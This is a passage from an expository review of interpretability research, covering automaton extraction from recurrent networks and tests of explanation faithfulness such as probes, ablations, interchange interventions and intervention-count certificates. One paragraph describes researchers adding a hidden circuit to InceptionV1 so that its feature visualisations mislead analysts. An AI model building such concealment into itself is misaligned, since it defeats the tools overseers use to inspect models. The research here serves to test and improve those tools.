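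Without noise, the network's hidden state always went to the same fixed point, so noise was not switching it between separate attractors for each state. With noise, the hidden state travelled in one direction around a closed orbit, which was larger when the noise was stronger. It moved slowly through two regions of the orbit, one for each common output, and quickly between them.

Six of the network's 150 units start the fast passages. Torre and colleagues call them "kick neurons". They form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. While the hidden state is in a slow region, their total input is well below zero, so they are silent. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 units, accumulate the noise and gradually bring one group of kick neurons to its threshold. The group then fires and pushes the hidden state towards the other slow region.

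To test this account, the researchers silenced the kick neurons or cut off the noise that reached them through the larger populations. Either intervention kept the network in one slow region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot the other region, while manipulating unrelated units left the switching intact. Fixed-point analysis was of limited help because the one fixed point does not explain the orbit.

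Clustering these hidden states would probably yield two clusters and a plausible two-state diagram that misdescribes the mechanism. The network's chance of switching depends on how much noise has built up and how close the hidden state is to the exit, whereas the Markov model's is 5% however long the current state has lasted. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as nearly periodic, a rhythm that a two-state Markov model lacks. Most of their checks compared the average frequencies of symbols and of changes between them, which can match despite this difference.

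The number of states can be misleading too. When the target models had three, four or five states in a chain, the networks produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how the output layer mapped the orbit to probabilities, without forming additional slow regions. It would therefore be wrong to infer five internal states from the success of a five-state model.

### Learned centroids

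Another option is to build discreteness into the network. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the network $k$ learned vectors, called centroids, and pull the hidden state towards them at every step. If $u_t$ is the result of the ordinary update and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the centroids, then

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

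The new hidden state is a weighted average of the centroids, and the temperature τ controls how strongly one centroid dominates. With a single unit and centroids at 1 and −1, the formula reduces to $h_t = \tanh(u_t/\tau)$. For τ = 0.5, this is the curve of the one-bit memory, and lowering τ makes it steeper. Wang and Niepert proved that as τ approaches zero, the network becomes a deterministic finite automaton if $h_t$ is its only memory.

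They trained GRUs with 50 centroids on the Tomita grammars and recovered the smallest correct automaton for grammars 1 to 4 and 7. They did not attempt grammars 5 and 6, because an ordinary GRU had not learned those within an hour.

The theorem applies at low temperatures, but the networks normally ran at τ = 1, where the hidden state can still be a blend. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022), an extended version of the study, shows how much accuracy is lost when the states are made more discrete. The table gives test errors for LSTMs on film reviews and on handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time. The LSTMs in all but the first row have "peephole" connections, which feed the cell state, an LSTM's second memory, into the gates.

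| Network | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary LSTM with peepholes | 10.3% | 1.5% |
| Centroids, blended | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Centroids, nearly one at a time | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Centroids, sampled at random | 11.0% | 6.7% |

Blending centroids gives better results than ordinary networks, but forcing the network to choose one centroid gives worse results. Even the stricter versions are not finite automata, because the centroids do not restrict the cell state. A GRU has no cell state, so it satisfies the theorem's condition. Its error on the digits was 13.6%.

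A state-regularised LSTM with peepholes, trained to recognise balanced parentheses with nesting depths of up to five, made errors on 0.1% of strings with depths of 10 to 20, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary LSTM. It used mainly two centroids, for "accept" and "reject", and kept the nesting depth in the cell state. The centroids are therefore easy to read but don't show the count that the network uses to solve the task.

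### DeepDFA

Umili and Capobianco, in *DeepDFA*, remove the ordinary recurrent update altogether. Their hidden state is a list of probabilities, one for each state of an automaton, and each symbol $x$ has a matrix $T_x$ of transition probabilities:

$$h_t = h_{t-1}\,T_{x_t}, \qquad T = \text{softmax}(\theta/\tau)$$

Training adjusts θ while τ gradually falls, which pushes every row of each matrix towards a single 1 and the rest 0s. For parity, the matrix for the symbol 1 should swap Even and Odd. If it swaps them with a probability of 0.9, then after ten 1s the network gives Even, the correct state, a probability of only 0.55, and the probability of the correct state approaches 0.5 as more 1s follow. With exact 0s and 1s, the state stays correct for strings of any length.

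The final automaton comes from evaluating the network at a temperature close to zero and then removing redundant states with a standard algorithm. On all seven Tomita grammars, it had the right number of states and correctly classified every 90-symbol test string, although the training strings had at most 30 symbols. The results were the same with 1% of the training labels wrong.

Most of the sharpening happens after training. Umili and Capobianco multiply τ by 0.999 in each round, so even their maximum of 200 rounds reduces it only from 1 to 0.82. They report that the soft and hard versions are already equally accurate when τ is about 0.8, so the remaining sharpening does not reduce accuracy on these tasks.

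DeepDFA's main limitation is its narrow scope. It can learn only regular languages, and the tests used alphabets of two or three symbols. The number of weights grows with the size of the alphabet and the square of the number of states, so 100 states and a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 100 million weights. The user must also allow for more states than the task requires. In one test, DeepDFA needed an allowance of at least 70 states to learn a 20-state language.

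### Transducers from hidden states

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* applies a milder constraint to harder data. A transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads. For example, it can turn "run" plus the tags for third person singular into "runs". The method first aligns the letters of each input and output, then trains a simple recurrent network to predict the output for the next input symbol. It clusters the hidden states with k-means and splits any cluster in which the same symbol often leads to conflicting results.

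During training, a penalty keeps the spectral norm of the weight matrices small. This norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, so a small value helps the network shrink differences between hidden states. The penalty cannot be too strong, however. For the one-unit network, the norm is the size of $w$, and the unit cannot hold its bit if the norm is below 1. The researchers found that the penalty made extraction more robust, but their published ablations do not measure its effect.

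On word inflection, the extracted transducers were sometimes as accurate as those that linguistics students had written by hand, a job that takes an expert about forty hours. For Cebuano, both got 86.5% of test words right, but for Ingrian the extracted transducer got only 43.8% right, compared with 92.9% for the handwritten one. Accuracy was lower on pronunciation, ranging from 5.7% for Korean to 59.8% for Romanian. One reason is that the network reads from left to right, so it must choose a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it has seen the next letter.

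These figures measure the transducers' accuracy, not their fidelity to the networks. The transducers are also hard to read. The one for Cebuano has 280 states, while the handmade version does the same job with 30.

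## How faithfulness is defined and tested

Someone who offers the two-state parity automaton as an explanation of a trained network could be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before it:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | The automaton and the network accept the same strings. | They agree on many strings, including unusual ones. |
| Matching states | Even and Odd each correspond to an identifiable pattern in the hidden state. | A simple classifier can tell from the hidden state which state the automaton is in. |
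| Matching effects | Changing the pattern for Even into the pattern for Odd changes later outputs as the automaton predicts. | Researchers make the change and get the predicted output. |

Fidelity is evidence only for claims about a network's outputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make this point about LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to a given one. LIME uses only those outputs, so it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but work differently. Automata extracted with L* have the same limitation. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss and colleagues aim for an automaton that is "observably equivalent" to the network in how it classifies strings. Observable equivalence is a claim about outputs, although they also write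 that the automaton describes the network's state dynamics.

Evidence for matching states often comes from a probe, a classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's activations, such as parity (whether a string has had an odd or even number of 1s so far). Barez and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels as well. If it scores 95% on parity and 60% on random labels, only the 35-point difference counts as evidence. Even then, the network may not use the information the probe detects. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a simple network in which a probe succeeds on information that has no effect on the output.

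### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

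An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The map would help people decide when to trust the model's answer, but it would not show which words the model relied on.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation or on the correct answers to the task. By this standard, the finding that over 90% of participants approved of the connections in Kwon and colleagues' circuits is evidence only of plausibility. The accuracy of an extracted automaton is not evidence of faithfulness either. The standard still allows some human judgement, such as raters deciding whether a set of image patches all show a horse's ear, because they are judging the patches and not how convincing the explanation is.

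Jacovi and Goldberg also identify assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this were true, matching outputs would be enough to show that two models reason in the same way, but networks can solve parity in different ways. Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. When Qin and colleagues changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the interactions changed. Under this assumption, that change would count against the explanation, but Qin and colleagues took it as a sign of instability in the model.

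A single counterexample shows that a method is not perfectly faithful, and critics can nearly always find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which could vary between models, tasks, or kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues formalize this idea, letting the user choose how to compare the explanation with the network, which changes to test, and how to combine the results. The last choice can matter a great deal, because an explanation that is right in 99% of cases has a high average, but its worst case may be the one that matters for safety.

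### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful. Her argument has four premises, the last of which follows from what she means by a black box:

1. An explanation is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the original's behaviour.
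2. If it were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original.
3. Nobody who had such an explanation would need the original, which would itself have been interpretable.
4. The original is too complicated for anyone to understand.

Any explanation people can understand must therefore differ from the original model somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If users cannot tell when it is wrong, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

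The second premise is the weakest. As Geiger and colleagues point out, anyone with a network's weights already has a complete low-level account of it. People lack a simpler account that is still true of the network. An account can leave out detail and still be true. For instance, the two-state automaton correctly describes a network that solves parity by counting, even though the two are not identical.

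Despite this reply, Rudin's practical advice still largely holds. If an automaton matches a network on every input, it could replace the network. But many explanations cover only part of a network, and a true account of how VGG-16 detects a horse's ear, for example, could not replace VGG-16.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue instead that an explanation can be faithful enough to be useful. They accept that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and infer that it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. If they mean that outputs must differ, this does not follow, because the parity automaton loses the count without giving a wrong answer, but they are probably right to expect deviations for large networks. Their argument answers Rudin's point about the 10% only if someone has measured where the errors occur. LISOR's automata for film reviews, for example, disagreed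 with their networks on roughly a quarter of the reviews, and an overall agreement figure does not show which ones.

Rudin also objects that two models may rely on different features even if their outputs agree perfectly. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. A good imitation therefore cannot show whether COMPAS uses race.

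Her alternative is to build models that are interpretable from the start and so provide their own faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg respond that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. The ProtoPNets that relied on JPEG compression while displaying matching bird parts support their point.

### Agreement on unusual inputs

The simplest test compares the explanation with the network on inputs unlike those used to build it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with small transformers, networks in which each position in a sequence draws information from others. A transformer decides where to look by comparing a vector called a query at one position with vectors called keys elsewhere. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets of 20 types,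 nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the keys and queries in one of two ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most.
- They replaced each vector with the nearest of a set of cluster centres.

With only four directions, the simplified model almost always made the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying the model by clustering produced a similar gap. The simplified vectors preserved coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new patterns.

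A third simplification, which made the second layer attend only to the single best-matching position, erred in the other direction. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original network, which scored about 75%, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated the network. The automata that classified long strings correctly when their recurrent networks failed were misleading in the same way.

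Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code. For words that had appeared earlier in the same function, simplifying one component reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other programming languages. The gap between Java and the other languages was much smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

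They note that their clustering method has precedents in automaton extraction, so the warning applies there too. Clustering hidden states from a wider range of strings might help, but a distinction can be important to the network and still account for little of the variation in its activations. For example, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reduced a network's activations to their two main directions of variation. The network could still identify an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four directions.

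The opposite problem arises when researchers apply an explanation derived from unusual inputs to ordinary ones. A feature visualisation is an image generated to make a unit respond as strongly as possible, like those that Olah and colleagues used to study the unit for cats and cars. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that such images can be completely misleading. The researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a generated image. The circuit outputs the response of one unit, such as a unit for feathers, when the input is a photograph, and that of another, such as a unit for doughnuts, when it is a generated image. A visualisation of the circuit's output therefore shows a doughnut, although the output responds to feathers in photographs. Changing the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way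 reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Few networks will contain a deliberate deception, so Geirhos and colleagues' test of an unmodified InceptionV1 matters more than their test of networks altered to deceive. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activations for visualisations differed from those for photographs of the same class about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated classes differed from each other. They became more similar only in the last third. The visualisations were of last-layer units, so the result does not directly cover filters in the middle of the network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

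### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for heat maps:

1. Compute a heat map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue down through the network until every layer is random.
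4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. For two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map.

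Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. An explanation of how images relate to their labels should differ between such a network and one trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation again produced maps that looked plausible for the network trained on shuffled labels.

These results depend partly on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both give maps that outline the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore pass on another. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a map can change with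 the weights and still be wrong.

The same randomisation control is useful for other kinds of explanation. The universal matching of AND and OR interactions, for instance, would hold under any randomisation. Kolen's experiment with untrained recurrent networks was in effect an early version of this test for clusters of hidden states.

### Removing components

Ablation means removing part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to some reference value. Removing a circuit tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and removing everything else tests whether it is sufficient. If $M$ is a measure of performance, Barez and colleagues define the two scores as

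$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{circuit removed})}{M(\text{whole network})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{everything else removed})}{M(\text{whole network})}$$

By this measure, the circuits that Kwon and colleagues found in ResNet-50 have a necessity of 0.63, compared with 0.09 for random filters. But the zero point of class scores is arbitrary, and adding 10 to every class's score would reduce the circuits' necessity to 0.40 without changing the network's probabilities. The comparison with random filters is therefore more informative than the necessity value alone, and Barez and colleagues recommend using random sets of the same size.

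A sufficiency above 1 is a warning sign because it means the circuit performs better than the network it is supposed to reproduce. On ImageNet-A, for example, the certified circuits of Anani and colleagues have a sufficiency of about 13, which is too high for them to be reproducing the network's behaviour.

Redundancy complicates both the necessity and sufficiency scores. If either of two filters is enough to recognise a wheel, removing one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If the network needs both filters, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. They also want researchers to check whether the same circuit emerges from repeated runs and whether removing it damages unrelated behaviours.

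### Swapping internal states

Ablation can show that a component matters, but not what information it carries. An interchange intervention can test this by running the network on one input, the base, while replacing some activations with those from another input, the source. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three digits, $x + y + z$, and the hypothesis that the network first computes $x + y$ and stores it at a particular location. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying the activations at that location from source to base should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the hypothesis is right. The output will stay at 6 if the location has no effect, and will be 15 if the location holds the complete sum and alone determines the output.

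The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) summarises it, an explanation is faithful if changing the network and then translating the result into the explanation's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the explanation. In practice, researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swaps change nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs.

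For parity, consider an invented network with two hidden units, $a$ and $b$. Both start at Even and switch whenever the network reads a 1, but the output depends only on $b$. The network is always right. A probe could read parity perfectly from $a$, and a researcher who clustered the values of $a$ would extract the correct automaton. To test whether $a$ really serves as the automaton's state:

1. Run the network on the base prefix 100, which has one 1. Both units are at Odd.
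2. Run it on the source prefix 0110, which has two 1s. Both units are at Even.
3. Copy one or both units from the source run into the base run.
4. Continue with the suffix 01 and compare the output with the automaton's prediction. After a swap, the automaton should go from Even to Even on 0 and to Odd on 1, and accept.

| Units copied | $(a, b)$ after copying | After 0 | After 1 | Network | Automaton |
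|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Odd, Odd | Odd, Odd | Even, Even | Rejects | Rejects |
| Both | Even, Even | Even, Even | Odd, Odd | Accepts | Accepts |
| $b$ only | Odd, Even | Odd, Even | Even, Odd | Accepts | Accepts |
| $a$ only | Even, Odd | Even, Odd | Odd, Even | Rejects | Accepts |

The last row refutes the claim about $a$, which neither the outputs nor the probe could have done. The test works only if the two prefixes differ in parity. If the source were 111, the automaton would predict no change, and copying $a$ would appear to work. An irrelevant unit therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing, when half of all pairs have the same parity.

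Copying both units is a weak test because a recurrent network's later behaviour depends only on its complete hidden state and the symbols still to come. After a full swap, the network continues as if it had read 0110 at the start, so the result is its normal answer to 011001. Swapping whole hidden states within a cluster can still show whether they all lead to the same future outputs, but so can running the network on the corresponding strings. Finding out which part of the hidden state carries the information requires swapping only part of it.

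Swaps have an advantage over setting activations to zero because the network itself produces each copied value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that restricting changes to such values may be more natural for neural networks. However, a swap can still combine values in a way the network never does on its own, as when copying only $b$ produces the state (Odd, Even). That is harmless here, but a real network might respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar combination.

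Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained several quantifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread". BERT, a transformer, was 88% accurate, and swaps showed that its internal structure partly matched a tree-shaped logical procedure for the task. An LSTM showed no such structure, but it was only 46% accurate, so there was little reason to expect it had learned the procedure.

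The information may also be spread over many units. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a method that learns a rotation of the activations, so that a swap can replace one direction instead of one unit. This lets the test cover more cases but also gives the researcher more freedom to find a match. According to Barez and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that even a network with random weights can appear to implement a chosen algorithm if the mapping between network and explanation is complex enough. Swap experiments therefore need a random network as a control, just as heat maps do.

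Swaps can also be used for training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network so that swapping its activations has the effects that a chosen causal model predicts. The filter loss instead rewards a filter for responding in one place, regardless of how that response affects the output.

### Tests of part graphs, trained filters and automata

The main evidence for the faithfulness of explanatory graphs is the part purity ratings, which concern matching states. The image reconstructions were the first half of a sufficiency test, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the edited feature maps through the rest of the classifier.

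Zhang et al. and Liang et al. both tested trained filters by ablation, so their evidence concerns the filters' effects on the output. A stricter test of what a filter represents would be to copy a "head" filter's responses from one bird image to another and check whether the prediction changes as it should if the second bird had the first bird's head.

Researchers have tested extracted automata mostly by their outputs, sometimes on strings much longer than the training strings. Weiss and colleagues' counterexample search is a particularly demanding version of this test. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* calls its automata "faithful", but its stated aim is to capture the network's behaviour.

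The automata of van Rossem and Saxe are tied more closely to the hidden states because they are built from the network's own hidden vectors and updates. Swapping a whole hidden vector could therefore contradict the automaton only where the researchers had merged vectors that were not quite identical. Swapping single units or directions would test where in the 100 hidden units the network stores the parity, which their extraction does not show.

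## Why different explanations can pass the same tests

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow it only one value. By analogy, a network's explanation is non-identifiable if two incompatible explanations meet the same standard.

A network with four hidden units is enough to show the problem. Its task is "exclusive or" (XOR), which means answering yes if exactly one of its inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. It answers yes when $y = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$ is positive, and each hidden unit replaces negative values with zero:

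| $a, b$ | $h_1$: $a+b$ | $h_2$: $a+b-1$ | $h_3$: $a-b$ | $h_4$: $b-a$ | $h_1-2h_2$ | $h_3+h_4$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two units form a circuit that computes "at least one, but not both". The last two form a circuit that computes "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Setting either pair to zero leaves every answer unchanged, so each circuit is sufficient but not necessary. Of the 15 non-empty sets of units, six give perfect answers by themselves.

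Interchange interventions are a stricter test. If the first circuit is the whole mechanism, copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to no. But $h_4$ is still 1, so the answer remains yes. Each circuit correctly predicts the result of the swap for 12 of the 16 pairs of inputs. The swaps therefore show that both explanations are incomplete, but give no reason to prefer either.

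### Counting every valid explanation

To find out how common this is in trained networks, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched networks small enough to check exhaustively. In one that solved XOR with two hidden layers of three units, they found 85 circuits that each gave perfect answers alone. On average, there were 536 valid ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where swaps had exactly the predicted effects. Each algorithm had at least one, so perfect swap results did not single out an explanation either.

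Some of these explanations are more alike than their number suggests. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another XOR network. In half of them, the first unit means "not both inputs are 1", and in the other half it means "neither input is 1". The unit's activation falls as more inputs are 1, so both descriptions are true, and the choice between them depends on where one sets the threshold between low and high activation.

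Other readings differ only in situations that no input produces. Suppose one later unit, $P$, is 1 when the inputs are equal, and another, $Q$, is 1 unless both inputs are 1. In one reading the output is "not $P$", and in another it is "$Q$ and not $P$". These disagree only if $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, which would require the inputs to be different and both 1. A researcher could create that combination by copying the values of $P$ and $Q$ from different runs, and the two readings would then predict opposite answers.

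The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so networks with many tasks may be less ambiguous. Still, none of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

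### Thirty networks that solve parity

Separately trained networks can also store the same information differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 gated recurrent networks with six hidden units each to compute the parity of strings of six 0s and 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

They tested every set of hidden units with swaps like those in the earlier two-unit parity example, using prefixes and suffixes of three symbols. Two prefixes and a suffix give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, so they could calculate each set's exact success rate, which is how often the output matched the automaton's prediction. The smallest set with a success rate above 0.9 had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

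These networks may all have the same mechanism at the level of the two-state automaton, since each set of units encodes whether the state is Even or Odd. They differ in how many units one must change to overwrite that information. This difference can be small, because the number of units counted as necessary depends on a threshold. During one network's training, the best three-unit set's score rose past the threshold of 0.9 and the measured size dropped from four units to three, while accuracy was 100% before and after.

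### What it costs to establish a claim

In larger networks, researchers can only sample interventions. He and colleagues therefore calculated how many a claim requires. They call a procedure a certificate if its probability of asserting a false claim is at most α, whatever the network's mechanism. The cost depends on the information distance:

$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'})$$

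Here θ is the actual mechanism and θ′ ranges over all mechanisms that would make the claim false. $P^a$ is the distribution of outcomes for intervention $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much evidence an average trial gives for the first distribution over the second. $D^*$ is the evidence per trial, with the best mix of interventions, against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false.

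To keep the error rate at α, the accumulated evidence has to reach about log(1/α). A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Suppose the claim is that a certain set has a success rate above 0.9, and its true rate is 0.95. The most similar false case is a rate of exactly 0.9, so $D^*$ is 0.0167. With α = 0.05, the minimum is 3.0/0.0167, or about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 0.91, the minimum is about 5,200. Near the threshold, the cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the case for anyone who compares only outputs when another mechanism would produce the same ones.

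The wording of a claim also affects how much testing it requires. To show that some set of at most three units suffices, researchers need to find only one such set, which He and colleagues call a witness. To show that no smaller set suffices, they must rule out all six single units and all 15 pairs in a network with six hidden units.

The difference is much greater in language models, where He and colleagues measured circuits in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They needed between 32 and 45,000 interventions to certify that some small set of heads was sufficient, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair.

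The usual practice is to test many sets on the same batch of prompts and see whether any scores above the threshold. In GPT-2 models, with batches of 100 prompts, this produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so 16% of the time. This happens mainly because some of the hundreds of candidate sets will score above their true rate by luck, and the method reports the best score. The certificate from He and colleagues corrects for the number of candidates and produced none of these false claims in 3,600 tests.

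A certificate of this kind protects against sampling error but not against non-identifiability. In the XOR network, two different pairs of units each satisfy the claim that two units are enough when the rest are set to zero. Neither this kind of certificate nor the stability guarantee of Certified Circuits establishes that the circuit is the right explanation.

### How the analyst's choices change the result

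The XOR circuits passed the sufficiency test because the excluded units were set to zero. Setting them to their average values, another common choice, adds 0.5 to $y$ on every input for either circuit, so the network always outputs yes and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found similar sensitivity in a well-known circuit from GPT-2. The circuit works out who receives something. For example, if John and Mary go to a shop and John buys flowers, the flowers are for Mary. Its discoverers had reported that it preserved 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues found that this score could exceed 100% or fall below 0%, depending on whether they ablated components or connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated positions in the sentence separately.

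The result even depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the percentages for the two sentences gives 125%.

Some of these disagreements arise because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the symbols. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. But positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's values with those from another input changes nothing, and the connection can be left out. When the researchers defined the correct circuit by the same ablation that the search used, all three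 search methods they tested found it perfectly. A claim to have found the circuit for a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices together on the same GPT-2 task: the search objective, the ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement values, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, giving the layers mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

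Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour came from a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement was between circuits of very different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the layers named still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real about the network, but not reliably enough for two analysts to expect the same answer. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the surviving circuits came from a single metric because the threshold rule rejected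 most circuits from other metrics.

### When any map is allowed

Interchange interventions need a map between the network's activations and the variables of the explanation. The map can assign each variable its own units or, like the learned rotation described earlier, convert the activations into new coordinates first. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under a few assumptions, if this conversion can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.

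Such a map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a different hidden state, the map can identify the input from that state, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs and store it in one coordinate. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of coordinate values into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation that the network is supposed to do according to the explanation.

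Researchers have found nonlinear maps that work even for networks with random weights. On the same kind of names task, linear maps came close to perfect swap results only after the language model had been trained. However, a nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the sentences used to fit it. Testing on new inputs is therefore one defence, though the theorem does not establish how different those inputs must be.

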